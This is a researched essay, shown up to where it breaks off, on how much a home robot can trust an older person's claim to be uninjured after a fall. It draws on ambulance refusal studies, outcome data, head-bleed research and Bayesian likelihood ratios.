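# Whether a robot should accept a person's statement that they are uninjured

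## What a person may mean by "I'm not hurt"

People who have fallen or taken a blow often tell whoever comes to help that they are fine. A robot that hears this has to decide whether to accept it, ask again, or call for help. Ambulance crews face the same choice every day, so most of the evidence comes from emergency medicine, and much of the argument comes from the law and ethics of refusing care. Falls among older people are the most common case. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, more than one in four people aged 65 and over fall each year, and fewer than half of them tell their doctor. Only about 37% of those who fall report an injury that needed medical treatment or limited their activity for at least a day.

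Suppose a home robot finds a 78-year-old woman on her kitchen floor. She takes a blood thinner, a drug that slows clotting. The robot asks whether she is hurt. She says, "I'm fine, don't call anyone," and gets up slowly.

### A report and a refusal

A person who says "I'm fine, don't call anyone" is both denying injury and refusing to have anyone called. The denial is a factual claim, which is true or false whatever the person wants to happen next. The refusal is a decision, so it cannot be false, and other people can only respect it or override it. Evidence that the person is injured is not automatically a reason to override the refusal. A robot may believe or doubt the denial and, in either case, respect or override the refusal.

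| | The robot respects the refusal | The robot overrides the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **It treats "I'm fine" as true** | It makes no call, and she goes back to making supper. | It accepts that the fall did no damage but rings her doctor, because a faint may have caused it. |
| **It treats "I'm fine" as doubtful** | It tells her that a head injury can be painless at first, urges her to see a doctor, and makes no call. | It calls an ambulance over her objection. |

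Ambulance crews regularly doubt a patient's report and still respect the patient's refusal of care. In *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, McNeilly, Maggiore and colleagues (2025) use the term "high-risk refusal" for a patient who declines care although the crew suspects a life-threatening emergency. If the patient is able to make the decision, the crew must accept it. There is also a medical reason to call for help even when the report is believed, because a person unhurt by a fall may have fallen because of an acute illness. For that reason, McNeilly and colleagues warn crews against dismissing such a call as a "lift assist", which means helping someone up with no plan to transport them.

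Records are hard to interpret when they don't separate a person's report of being uninjured from a refusal of help. In the English county of Lincolnshire in 2004, ambulance crews had to take every emergency patient to hospital unless the patient signed a form that staff called "refusal to travel". Shaw, Dyas and colleagues (2006), in *Are they really refusing to travel?*, reviewed 397 of these cases. Crews had explicitly noted a refusal against advice in only 32 of them (8%). In over half the cases where crews gave their own reason for leaving the patient at home, they said they saw no injury or only a minor one. Most of these "refusals" were apparently agreements between patient and crew. In one case, the patient hadn't asked for help, and a neighbour had called against their wishes. The crews wrote the records and may have misread their patients. Even so, a robot that logged every "I'm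 fine" as "declined help" would also confuse reports of being uninjured with refusals.

People also refuse help without claiming to be unhurt. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) followed 110 people over 90 in Cambridge for a year. In 141 falls, the person was alone, could not get up, and had a call alarm. In 113 of those falls (80%), the person did not use the alarm to summon help. One woman was wearing her alarm but did not use it because she was afraid of going into hospital. Another participant wanted to manage unaided and found it annoying to need help. Not everyone chose to go without help, since about a third of the participants had severe cognitive impairment and some could not reach the button.

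It also matters how much the woman in the kitchen has refused. "Don't call anyone" rules out the ambulance and probably her daughter, but not obviously a second question or a look at the back of her head. Escalation means any step beyond accepting her answer, so it includes steps much smaller than an emergency call, some of which may not go against her wishes.

### How a sincere answer can be wrong

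Some injuries cause no signs or symptoms at the time a person is asked about them. The most important of these here is a slow bleed inside the skull. The brain shrinks with age, which leaves room for blood to collect for a while before the pressure does harm. *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients* (Eichinger, Robb and colleagues, 2021) describes how a patient with such a bleed can converse normally and then decline fast, which clinicians call "talk and deteriorate".

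Clinicians grade consciousness with the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS), which adds scores for eye opening, speech and movement to give a total from 3 to 15. A person who has her eyes open, knows where she is and follows instructions scores 15. Confused speech lowers the total by one point. The woman in the kitchen would probably score 14 or 15, and "I'm fine" does not show which, because a confused person can say it too.

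Even a person with a normal Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) score can have bleeding inside the skull. Dubucs, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Risk stratification for significant acute traumatic intracranial hemorrhage in older adults*, studied 1,620 people aged 65 and over who came to five European emergency departments with a head injury after a ground-level fall. All had a GCS of 13 to 15 and a brain scan. The scans showed significant bleeding in 72 of them (4.4%), ten of whom died of the injury. Only 25 of the 72 scored below their own usual GCS. Fifteen had none of the symptoms on the doctors' list, which included headache, vomiting, confusion, memory loss and blackout, so any of them could have sincerely said "I'm fine."

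A doctor could still have picked out these fifteen patients. Dubucs and colleagues derived two decision rules from their data, one of which relies on physical examination alone, and both rules flagged all 72 patients. So each of the fifteen must have had something to find, such as a visible sign of a blow to the forehead or scalp, and someone who knew where to look was better placed than the patient to suspect a bleed. The rules were checked only on the patients they were derived from, and nobody has yet validated them on others. A person answering a robot has even less to go on, because the robot asks within minutes, when a headache may not have started, whereas half of these patients took two hours or more to reach hospital.

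*Cranial CT is a mandatory tool to exclude asymptomatic cerebral hemorrhage* (Schindler, Best and colleagues, 2023) covers 227 patients in Frankfurt who were more like the woman in the kitchen. All were 65 or over and on some form of blood thinner, about three quarters of them on aspirin. Seventeen had bleeding on the scan, including 8 of the 160 patients without symptoms (5%). The equivalent figure from Dubucs and colleagues works out to 15 of 872 (1.7%). The gap probably has something to do with definitions, since the Frankfurt team counted any bleeding, and with the use of old hospital charts, where patients whose symptoms went unrecorded would appear symptom-free. Both teams studied people with a known or suspected head injury, and the woman may not have hit her head at all.

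Her blood thinner is a weaker warning than it sounds. Dubucs and colleagues found no extra risk of bleeding among people on these drugs. *The role of routine cranial CT imaging in geriatric head trauma*, a 2025 analysis from a German trauma centre, found none for long-term anticoagulants, though it cites another study in which antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin raised the odds. Doctors may scan people on blood thinners more readily, which would bring more low-risk patients into that group and make the comparison less reliable. The drugs may also affect how much a person bleeds more than whether bleeding starts. The CDC still specifically mentions blood thinners when it advises older people who hit their heads to see a doctor right away.

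Bleeding can also begin hours or days after a head injury. *Delayed Anticoagulation-Related Intracranial Haemorrhage after Minor Head Injury* describes a patient on a blood thinner who bled after a normal first scan. This seems to be rare. *No delayed intracranial hemorrhage in head injury patients on oral anticoagulants* (2026) reports no such case among 215 patients, which puts the likely upper limit on the rate at 1.7%. The more pressing possibility for the robot is that the woman is already bleeding and cannot feel it.

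### Why someone might hide an injury

She might also know she is hurt and not say so. The motive mentioned most often is fear of losing independence. Nicole Osevala, a physician at Penn State University, said in a university news release that older people worry a fall will lead to a move into assisted living or a nursing home (HealthDay, *Seniors may keep falls a secret*). Others want to spare their families. For *I don't want to be a burden*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 older adults in Changsha, China, and some had kept minor falls from their children to avoid troubling them. A 67-year-old woman in *Views and experiences of Malaysian older persons about falls and their prevention* said nothing to her husband because the worry might raise his blood pressure.

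A person may say they are unhurt because they are embarrassed, want to reassure others, or worry about the cost of care. Residents interviewed for *There is more to life than risk avoidance* (2018) found falls shameful, particularly if one led to an unnecessary hospital visit, and some hid pain to reassure staff and relatives. *Sustaining agency after a fall* (2026) describes people who avoided healthcare visits because of the cost. If somebody struck the woman, she may keep quiet out of fear, shame or self-blame, which Eichinger and colleagues list among the reasons elder abuse goes unreported. They estimate that as many as four in five cases are not reported.

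Much of this may not apply to the kitchen, because nearly all of it concerns people who conceal a fall from a relative or a doctor, often a minor fall and long afterwards. The robot already knows about the fall, so the woman could hide only the injury, and the residents who masked their pain are the closest match. Some under-reporting is also due to forgetting. In one of the two cohorts in *Comparison of Retrospective and Prospective Falls Reporting Among Community-Dwelling Older People*, 18 of 56 people who had recorded falls in a diary did not mention any at a later visit, but 17 of the 71 with no falls in their diaries reported one. Concealment would not produce errors in both directions. Still, if the robot passes on what the woman says to her daughter, she has the same reason to keep quiet with the robot as with her daughter.

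A person's denial of injury may also be neither fully sincere nor fully insincere. Some of the people Zhu and colleagues interviewed seemed to deny their risk of falling so they could keep seeing themselves as capable. In *Attitudes of older people with mild dementia and mild cognitive impairment*, three of the seven patients who said they had never fallen gave interviews, alone or with a relative, that included accounts of what sounded like falls. "I'm fine" can mean "nothing hurts", "nothing hurts enough to bother anyone", or "I am not the sort of person who needs an ambulance".

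Someone who cares for a relative may play down their pain so they can stay at home. One patient in the Lincolnshire records would not leave a disabled daughter, and another had a wife to look after. Such responsibilities make a person's report that they are unhurt less credible, but can also make their refusal to leave home more reasonable.

### What a crew can check and a robot cannot

McNeilly and colleagues estimate that patients decline treatment or transport in roughly 5% to 10% of ambulance calls. Their checklist for risky cases includes two full sets of vital signs, a blood sugar test, a heart tracing, a neurological examination, and a search for signs of injury and shock. The crew should also ask about alcohol, drugs and medicines, explain what might be wrong and what could happen if the patient stays at home, and tell her that she can change her mind and call back. They should also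 judge her decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular choice at a particular time. In practice, crews often do less. Shaw and colleagues found routine clinical observations in only 229 of their 397 cases.

A robot with a camera and a microphone can do some of this work. It can watch how she stands and walks, listen for slurred or muddled speech, notice blood on her face, and ask what day it is and whether she hit her head. It may also detect falls that no person reports. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) monitored seven residents of a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. Video review confirmed 74 falls. Staff, who relied on what they saw, heard and were told by residents, had recorded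 21. A ceiling-mounted depth camera detected 39, although more than half of its alarms were false. The recordings date from 2022 and 2023 and the falls came from six people, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. More importantly, the camera tracked posture, so it could detect that someone had fallen but not whether she was injured.

Most robots cannot part a person's hair and feel for a swelling, or press on a hip and watch for a wince, as a paramedic can. In the study by Dubucs and colleagues, 41 of the 72 people with significant bleeding had the main mark of impact on the scalp, defined as the part of the head that hair covers. A robot also cannot measure blood pressure without a cuff or similar instrument. Even with instruments, readings from older patients can be misleading, for ambulance crews as well as robots. Heart drugs can keep the pulse from speeding up after blood loss, and Eichinger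 and colleagues suggest treating a systolic pressure (the upper figure) below 110 as low in older patients, because many of them normally have high blood pressure.

A robot that has heard a person talk every day for a year may have an advantage over paramedics in judging whether she is confused or slow, because it can compare how she talks now with how she usually talks. Paramedics who have never met her have to ask somebody what is normal for her. The robot can also stay and ask again in an hour, which matters for an injury whose symptoms appear late.

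How the robot should respond while she stands at the counter depends on how reliable her "I'm fine" is as evidence, whether she is able to refuse help so soon after a possible blow to the head, and what the robot may do if she refuses.

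## What happened to people who refused care after an injury

Studies that followed ambulance patients who stayed at home provide the closest evidence of what could happen to the woman if the robot believes her and calls nobody. Among injured people of all ages, hospitals later admitted roughly 2 to 5 in every 100, and fewer than 1 in 100 died. Older people did noticeably worse. Only some of these patients had refused care, because most of the studies cover non-conveyance, which means any ambulance call that ends without transport to hospital, whether the patient or the crew decided it.

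### Injured patients who stayed at home

The most detailed figures come from a region of 1.7 million people in southwest Sweden. For *The non-conveyance of trauma patients in Swedish emergency medical services* (2024), Larsson, Eldh and colleagues randomly sampled the region's 2019 ambulance calls for injuries and had ambulance nurses read the records. Of 5,235 injured patients, 837 (16%) did not go to an emergency department with the ambulance. The researchers then checked hospital records from the following 72 hours and searched the population register for deaths.

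Within 72 hours, 136 of the 837 people visited an emergency department. Hospitals admitted 44 of those 136 (5% of the whole group), and two people needed intensive care. Most of the others, 605 people, had no recorded contact with a primary care centre or an emergency department.

A later hospital visit did not always mean someone had made a mistake. Crews sent a few patients to the emergency department by other transport after splinting their fractures. A quarter of the 136 patients who later went to hospital had first been referred to primary care. Nearly half of the 136 needed no intervention at the hospital, and three had surgery.

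The emergency department diagnosed an injury in only 21 of the 44 admitted patients: eight fractures, six head or spinal injuries, and seven injuries to the torso or limbs. Eight more patients had a medical illness. Most of the rest fell under "other", which included people whom doctors kept for observation without a diagnosis. So about 2.5% of the people who stayed behind entered hospital within three days with an identified injury.

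The crews had mostly not expected these admissions. They had graded the urgency of 38 of the 44 patients and placed 31 of those 38 in the lowest two of four grades, although most of the 44 had reported pain. Every ambulance in the region carries at least one registered nurse, usually with specialist training. A robot with a camera is unlikely to predict admissions better from appearance alone.

Seven of the 837 died within 30 days, all of them after a fall, and crews had recorded five of the seven as head injuries. Six of the seven died outside hospital, and the study does not establish what killed most of them. The deaths are consistent with slow bleeds inside the skull killing people who had seemed well, but all seven had other conditions, including circulatory disease, dementia, epilepsy and alcohol abuse. The one patient who died after admission had heart failure, and another, an elderly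 woman, was already receiving palliative care at home.

An older, larger American study, *The forgotten trauma patient* (Staudenmayer, Hsia and colleagues, 2012), found fewer admissions. It linked the ambulance records of 69,413 injured people in three California counties to hospital and death records. Crews did not transport 5,865 of them (8.5%). Of these, 1,616 (28%) later visited an emergency department and went home, 92 (1.6%) were admitted to hospital, and seven died. Staudenmayer and colleagues suggest that the deaths may have been preventable, but the death records covered a full year, so some of the seven may have died of causes other than the injury.

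It isn't clear why the Swedish admission rate is three times the Californian one. The Swedish total includes people whom crews had sent on to other care. The Californian researchers matched records by probable identity, so they may have missed some admissions. Neither study separates patients who refused care from those the crew thought could stay at home.

### People who turned down transport

*Refusal of Emergency Medical Transport After a Fall* (Barr, Selman and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had declined to go to hospital. One ambulance service in Camden County, New Jersey, logged 203 such calls between July 2021 and July 2022. The researchers left out people who lived in care facilities, which gave them 149 patients with an average age of 66, and they could match 116 of these to hospital records. They compared the 47 who needed an ambulance again within 30 days with the 69 who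 did not.

| Outcome after declining transport | Repeat callers (47) | Other patients (69) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visit within 30 days | 31 (66%) | 7 (10%) |
| Hospital admission within 30 days | 34 (72%) | 24 (35%) |
| Emergency department visit within six months | 20 (43%) | 7 (10%) |
| Hospital admission within six months | 26 (55%) | 20 (29%) |
| Death within one year | 6 (13%) | 7 (10%) |

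The main result is that repeat callers had 17 times the odds of an emergency department visit within 30 days. Much of this may be true by definition. If a man refuses transport on Monday, then calls again on Thursday and goes with the crew, the second call both makes him a repeat caller and leads to an emergency department visit. Repeat callers would therefore have more hospital visits than other patients even if they were no sicker.

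The six-month figures also can't be right if they are cumulative. Anyone who visited an emergency department within 30 days also visited one within six months, so the six-month count can't be lower than the 30-day count. But among repeat callers it drops from 31 to 20, and admissions drop in both groups. The numbers would make sense if the six-month rows left out the first 30 days, but the article labels them only as visits and admissions in six months.

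Even the 30-day rows are hard to interpret. Together they show that half of the people who declined to go to hospital after a fall (58 of 116) were admitted within a month, which is far above any other figure in this literature. They also show more people admitted than visiting an emergency department, perhaps because the visits row counts only people who went home the same day. So it would be unwise to assume that the woman in the kitchen has a 50% chance of admission. The deaths are easier to interpret, but only 13 people died, too few to show whether repeat callers were more likely to die.

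Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have followed up people who refused ambulance care. In *A patient-safety and professional perspective on non-conveyance in ambulance care*, Ebben, Vloet and colleagues (2017) reviewed 67 studies, several of them about refusals, and rated their quality as low to moderate. The largest refusal study, by Knight and colleagues (2003), used state-wide American records covering 26,574 patients. According to the review, about 80% of those with follow-up visited an emergency department within a week, 5% were admitted to hospital and 0.7% died.

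Those percentages are almost certainly too high for people who refuse care in general. The review gives 3,454 as the number of patients with follow-up, but that is exactly the sum of the emergency department visits, admissions, further ambulance calls and deaths, so it seems to count only people who had one of these outcomes. Out of all 26,574, the 174 admissions are 0.7% and the 25 deaths are about 0.1%. The review does the same with the Californian study, giving its 92 admissions as 5.4% of patients when the correct share is 1.6%. A designer who took a base rate from the review's summary could overestimate the danger several times over.

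In smaller studies, researchers telephoned people who had refused care but could not reach many of them. According to Ebben and colleagues, Cone and colleagues (1995) obtained follow-up on 54 of 81 refusers. Ten of the 54 had gone to an emergency department, and seven of those ten were admitted to hospital. The admission rate was 13% among the people traced, but among all 81 it could have been anywhere from 9%, if none of the 27 missing people were admitted, to 42%, if all of them were. Burstein and colleagues (1996) traced 199 of 321 refusers. Within a week, 95 of the 199 had sought more medical care, 51 of them at an emergency department.

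Sucov, Verdile and colleagues (1992), in *The Outcome of Patients Refusing Prehospital Transportation*, reached only 94 of 188 people who had refused. Six of the 94 had been admitted to hospital. The researchers thought that 6% was probably too low and concluded that telephone calls are an inadequate way to find out what happens to refusers. Calls to people's homes miss those who are in hospital or have died, but people who feel fine may be less inclined to talk to a researcher, so the figure could also be too high. Only nine of the 94 had been in accidents, whereas 33 had heart or breathing complaints, so the study is a poor guide to injuries.

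The most worrying result in the review comes from another study by Burstein and colleagues, published in 1998. Doctors spoke by telephone to 130 patients who had tried to refuse care and persuaded 61 to go to hospital. Researchers traced 66 of the other 69 within two or three days. Eight had entered hospital and four had died. That is a death rate of 6%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 15%. The patients had a mixture of complaints, and crews may have been more likely to involve a doctor when a patient already looked seriously ill.

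### Falls with an illness behind them

Many older people who fall want only a lift assist. The woman in the kitchen got up on her own, so she may be in better shape than most of these patients. But they are similar to her in age, and they also told a crew, or let it believe, that they did not need a hospital.

*Morbidity and Mortality Associated with Prehospital "Lift-assist" Calls* (Leggatt, Van Aarsen and colleagues, 2017) traced every lift-assist call in and around London, Ontario, during 2013. There were 804 calls from 414 people, whose average age was about 75. Within 14 days, 169 calls (21%) were followed by an emergency department visit, 93 (11.6%) by a hospital admission and 9 (1.1%) by a death. These percentages do not give the risk for a given person, because they are shares of calls and some people were counted repeatedly, including one who accounted for 34 calls.

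Most of the admitted patients were ill rather than injured. Infection was the most common diagnosis, with 31 of the 93 admissions. Nine patients had cancer or its complications, and the cancer was newly diagnosed in five of them. Eight patients, or 1% of the 804 calls, had newly diagnosed fractures, including broken hips and pelvises, though some of these may have come from a later fall. Another 11 admissions had "fall" as the diagnosis, a label that covered causes such as Parkinson's disease and low blood pressure from medication.

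In two other studies of lift assists, people also needed help again more often for illness than for injury. In *A descriptive study of the "lift-assist" call*, which covers 1,087 calls between 2004 and 2009, 47% of the return visits with usable patient details were for medical complaints and 8% were for falls and other injuries. HMP Global Learning Network's *Lift Assists and Their Connection to Mortality* (2025) describes a study of 428 people aged 60 and over in upstate New York who needed an ambulance again within a week of a lift assist. Crews attributed 61% of the later trips to hospital to a medical problem and 29% to an injury.

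The New York researchers studied only people who had called again, so their study doesn't show how often a lift assist goes wrong. Half of the second calls came within about 27 hours, and most within three days. If the woman's fall was the first sign of an illness, checking on her over the next day or two would give the robot a good chance of seeing her get worse.

The one much higher injury figure is in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Emergency Medical Services Becoming Active in Fall Prevention* (Speier, Kramer and colleagues, 2024), which reports that clinicians later find a traumatic injury in 23% of lift-assist patients. The paper takes this figure from an earlier study and does not give the number of patients a clinician examined. If only people who still hurt saw a clinician, the injured 23% could be a small share of everyone a crew had helped up.

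The label itself may cause crews to miss things. In Ontario, 113 of the 804 call records lacked at least one vital sign, and patient refusal explained only a small part of the gaps. Crews recorded no blood sugar reading in 44 of 160 calls to people with diabetes, although a reading is one of the easier ways to find out why a person with diabetes has fallen. In the New York study, crews formally recorded a walking assessment for fewer than half of the patients. A robot could at least assess walking by watching the woman cross the kitchen.

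"Are you hurt?" is a rather narrow question, because an older person who has fallen could truthfully answer no and still have pneumonia. Larsson and colleagues recommend that crews investigate the reason for a fall before they leave an older person at home. A robot would need to do the same, asking whether the person felt dizzy or blacked out and whether they have been unwell, as well as whether anything hurts.

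### Who carries the extra risk

Age makes the largest visible difference in the Swedish trauma study. The following are the rates of admission within 72 hours by age.

| Age | Injured patients who stayed behind | Admitted within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 142 | 3 (2%) |
| 18–39 | 210 | 5 (2%) |
| 40–64 | 181 | 6 (3%) |
| 65–79 | 155 | 15 (10%) |
| 80 and over | 135 | 15 (11%) |

Hospital admission was also more common among people who had fallen or had an existing illness. Hospitals admitted 28 of the 386 people who had fallen (7%) and 4 of the 123 injured by violence (3%), but none of the 157 injured in traffic accidents. They admitted 21 of the 187 patients with circulatory disease (11%), compared with 14 of the 492 with no previous illness (3%). These groups overlap heavily, because older people fall more and have more illnesses. Larsson and colleagues compared each characteristic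 separately, so their data can't show how much falling, illness and age each contributed to the risk.

A much larger study, *Non-conveyance of older adult patients* (Lederman, Lindström and colleagues, 2021), followed 17,809 adults in Stockholm who saw an ambulance crew in 2015 and stayed where they were. Within seven days, hospitals admitted 21% of those aged 65 and over and 13% of the younger adults. Ninety-eight older patients died (1.2%), compared with 12 younger ones (0.1%). The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for the type of complaint, the crew's urgency grade, abnormal vital signs and other factors.

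For a woman of 78 injured in a kitchen fall, the 10% among injured Swedes aged 65 to 79 is a better starting point than the 21%, although it covers three days instead of seven. Fewer than 5% of the older patients in Stockholm had an injury as their main complaint, while the largest group, about two in five, had complaints that crews could not classify. Injured patients also had about half the odds of admission of those with circulatory symptoms.

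Vital signs help identify people at risk, but an abnormal reading does not always mean a higher risk. In Stockholm, older patients with at least one abnormal reading had more than twice the odds of admission. In Ontario, however, patients with a fast pulse had less than half the odds of admission, after adjustment for age and a few other factors. Leggatt and colleagues suggest that a fast pulse may mean that the body is responding properly to strain, or that the patient does not take drugs that slow the heart and contribute to falls. It may also simply result from struggling to get off the floor. A robot that measured the woman's pulse and found it normal would have learned little about whether she needed a hospital.

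In New Jersey, 62% of the repeat callers took a blood thinner or an antiplatelet drug, compared with 43% of the others, and 57% could not walk, compared with 29%. Barr and colleagues did not find the same difference in drug use for the 27 people who had called four or more times in six months. Taking these drugs is also a sign of heart disease or a previous stroke, so even a reliable difference would not show that bleeding made people call again.

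### What nobody knows about the same people in hospital

None of these studies can show whether a refusal was harmful, because none can show how the same person would have fared in hospital. A woman who stays at home and dies a week later might have lived if she had gone, or she might have died anyway. In the case of the Swedish patient in palliative care, a hospital may have had nothing to offer that she wanted.

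Researchers have to compare people who refused care with other patients, and the results depend heavily on which patients they choose. Ebben and colleagues report an Australian study by Tohira and colleagues (2016) that compared 11,096 people whom crews had discharged at the scene with people who had gone to an emergency department and then home. Those discharged at the scene had about four times the odds of entering hospital within a day, and 1.8 times the odds of dying within a week. However, the comparison group included only the healthier emergency patients, because the departments had already examined everyone and admitted the sickest. The difference is therefore weaker evidence for going to hospital than it seems.

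Comparing people who stay at home with everyone taken to hospital by ambulance has the opposite problem. Lederman and colleagues cite a study in which 30-day mortality was lower among patients who were not taken to hospital than among those who were. Crews take obviously ill people to hospital, so we would expect this difference even if staying at home were somewhat dangerous. Leggatt and colleagues had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that they don't know how often similar patients come to harm after going to hospital or when they never call an ambulance.

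A better study would pair each refuser with someone who agreed to go to hospital and had the same age, kind of fall and findings. Even that would not account for why one person refused and the other accepted. Some refusers correctly judge that they are well. Others, like several of the people in the previous section, are frightened of hospital or have someone at home to look after, so their decision has little to do with how badly they are hurt.

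It is also hard to tell who refused care, even when there is a signed form, as the Lincolnshire records showed. One study in the review by Ebben and colleagues gives the reasons of 100 people aged 65 and over who had signed out against medical advice. Nineteen said the paramedics had implied that they did not need transport, and 40 were concerned about the cost of the ambulance or of emergency care. Someone who stays at home because a paramedic thought she looked well has been examined to some extent, but someone who refuses help from a robot would not have been.

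Crews also affect who ends up in a study of refusals, because they persuade some patients to go to hospital. In one study in the same review, 9 of 28 patients who spoke to a doctor by telephone agreed to go, compared with 9 of 109 who did not speak to one. Barr and colleagues think persuasion may also explain why abnormal vital signs did not predict later trouble in their data, because crews may have talked the patients with the worst readings into going. The patients left in a study of refusals are therefore those whom crews failed to persuade or did not try very hard to persuade. If most of the worrying cases went to hospital, low rates of harm among the rest don't show that a first refusal is safe to accept.

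Nearly all these studies also count only hospital visits, admissions and deaths, because those leave records. Someone who spends three weeks in bed with an untreated fracture and never calls a doctor counts as a success. This matters particularly for people who refuse care, because whatever made them turn down the ambulance may also keep them away from the emergency department the next day. Larsson and colleagues recommend that future studies measure lasting illness and disability instead of deaths.

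The Swedish figure of 10% could be too high or too low for the woman in the kitchen. Those patients had fallen or been hurt badly enough for someone to call an ambulance, and nobody has called one for her, which suggests her risk is lower. But an ambulance crew had also seen each of them and could take the worst cases to hospital. Nobody has examined her, so she could still have an injury that a paramedic would have found quickly.

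## How much a denial of injury tells an observer

About 10% of injured Swedes aged 65 to 79 whom ambulance crews did not take to an emergency department entered hospital within three days. That figure covers people who felt fine and people who did not. If the woman in the kitchen says she is fine, her own risk should be somewhat lower, and we can estimate how much lower by treating her answer the way a doctor treats a blood test. A normal blood test makes an illness less likely without ruling it out, and so does the answer of someone who is alert and sober. (Drink and confusion cause problems of their own, which come later.)

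The calculation needs two numbers. The base rate is the share of people in a given situation who are seriously injured, regardless of what they say. The likelihood ratio of an answer is the share of injured people who give it divided by the share of uninjured people who give it. If 40% of injured people and 80% of uninjured people say "I'm fine", the likelihood ratio is 0.5. If both groups say it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing from it about whether the person is injured.

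Bayes' rule, the theorem that describes how evidence should change a probability, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of injury are the chance that a person is injured divided by the chance that they are not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds of injury after the answer = odds of injury before the answer × likelihood ratio

With a base rate of 10% and a ratio of 0.5, the odds of injury fall from 1:9 to 1:18, a probability of 5.3%. When the risk is low, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so a ratio of 0.5 roughly halves the risk.

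### What "no pain" was worth in Sweden

Larsson and colleagues studied the ambulance records of 837 injured people who stayed behind. For 773 of them, the records show whether they had pain.

| | Admitted within 72 hours | Not admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pain** | 13 | 423 | 436 |
| **Pain** | 29 | 308 | 337 |
| **Total** | 42 | 731 | 773 |

Hospitals admitted 42 of the 773 people, a base rate of 5.4%. Thirteen of those 42 (31%) had no pain when the crew saw them, compared with 423 (58%) of the other 731. Dividing 31% by 58% gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. The odds of admission start at 42 to 731, about 1 to 17, and multiplying by 0.53 makes them about 1 to 33, a risk of 3.0%. This equals the proportion admitted among the people without pain (13 of 436) because the ratio came from the same table. A robot can also apply the ratio to people with a different base rate.

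For the woman in the kitchen, the base rate is her age group's 9.7%, and having no pain lowers her risk to about 5.4%. Among people aged 18 to 39, the base rate was 2.4%, and reporting pain, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would raise the risk to about 3.8%. So a 78-year-old who denies pain may still be more likely to end up in hospital than a 30-year-old who reports it. This assumes that pain is equally informative at every age, and the study does not break pain down by age. If older people feel or mention less pain from the same injury, her denial is even weaker evidence.

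The ratio of 0.53 is also uncertain because it is based on only 42 admissions. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.84. The 64 patients with no record of pain matter less, since the ratio would stay between 0.48 and 0.64 however many of them had been in pain.

A bigger difficulty is that crews had already screened these patients. They had presumably taken most people with severe pain to hospital, so the pain in the table is probably milder, and asking about pain might separate injured from uninjured people better right after a fall. But crews would also have taken some people who felt no pain but had an obvious wound or a worrying blood pressure. Including them would have made "no pain" look less reassuring.

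Pain also affects who goes to hospital. Of the patients with pain, 22% visited an emergency department within 72 hours, compared with 11% of those without. Among those who visited, the likelihood ratio for "no pain" was only about 0.69. A denial of pain may therefore seem more informative than it is, because the study would have counted people with painless injuries who stayed at home as uninjured.

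Having no pain is also not the same as being uninjured. Some of the admitted patients were ill rather than injured, and a question about pain was unlikely to identify most of them. "I'm fine" is even vaguer, since people also say it when they have pain that they would admit to if a nurse asked directly.

### Head injuries in people taking warfarin

A much larger study allows the same calculation for bleeding inside the skull. *AHEAD Study* (Mason, Kuczawski and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 3,534 adults who came to 33 emergency departments in England and Scotland with a head injury while taking warfarin, a common blood thinner. Their median age was 79, and 92% had fallen. The researchers defined an adverse outcome as death from the injury, brain surgery, a significant injury on the brain scan, or a return to hospital within ten weeks with a related complication.

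Overall, 208 patients (5.9%) had an adverse outcome. The rate was 4.3% among the 2,871 with a normal Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) score of 15, and 2.7% among the 1,973 of those who also had no record of headache, vomiting, memory loss or blackout.

A drop from 5.9% to 2.7% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.44. That is the product of about 0.72 for being alert, which doesn't depend on what the patients said about themselves, and about 0.61 for having no reported symptoms. Of the alert patients who had an adverse outcome, more than two in five had no recorded symptom.

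Suppose a robot had to get the risk below 1%, an arbitrary target. A risk of 5.9% is odds of 1 to 16, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so the person's answer would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.16. Even if every uninjured person gave the reassuring answer, no more than 16% of the injured could give it too. In the warfarin study, about 26% of the patients with adverse outcomes were alert and had no recorded symptoms, compared with only 58% of the other patients. A simple "I'm fine" is very unlikely to be more informative than a doctor's record of four specific symptoms.

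The 2.7% is a little hard to interpret because 1,171 of the 1,973 "symptom-free" patients had at least one symptom recorded as neither present nor absent. Entries for memory loss and headache were missing most often. Mason and colleagues suspect that clinicians recorded these symptoms less because they can't observe them, and because older patients with memory problems may not be able to report them. The risk was 2.1% among the 802 patients whose records ruled out all four symptoms. Patients with a missing entry for a symptom had a higher risk than patients recorded as not having it. A robot should therefore log a failure to answer separately from a denial.

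Doctors also scanned only the 60% of patients they thought needed it. They were probably less likely to scan people without symptoms, and a small bleed in someone they didn't scan would be counted only if it caused problems later. That would make the absence of symptoms look more reassuring than it is. This bias matters less if the aim is to predict harm, since a bleed that heals unnoticed has done the patient little damage.

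The two studies of older patients from the first section, in which everyone had a scan, give likelihood ratios on either side of this one. The ratio for having no symptoms works out to about 0.38 in the European study by Dubucs and colleagues and about 0.65 in the smaller Frankfurt study. The symptom lists, patients and definitions of bleeding all differ, so averaging the ratios would be misleading. But an honest report of no symptoms seems to cut the risk by roughly a third to two thirds. None of these studies measured the bare statement "I'm fine", which probably cuts it by less.

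### Why an injured person may feel nothing at first

An alert person can be badly wounded and truthfully say that nothing hurts. Doctors knew this long before anyone counted cases. *Pain Sensitivity*, a history of medical ideas about pain, quotes the surgeon John Erichsen, who wrote in his 1853 textbook that injuries "in the heat of action" often go unnoticed.

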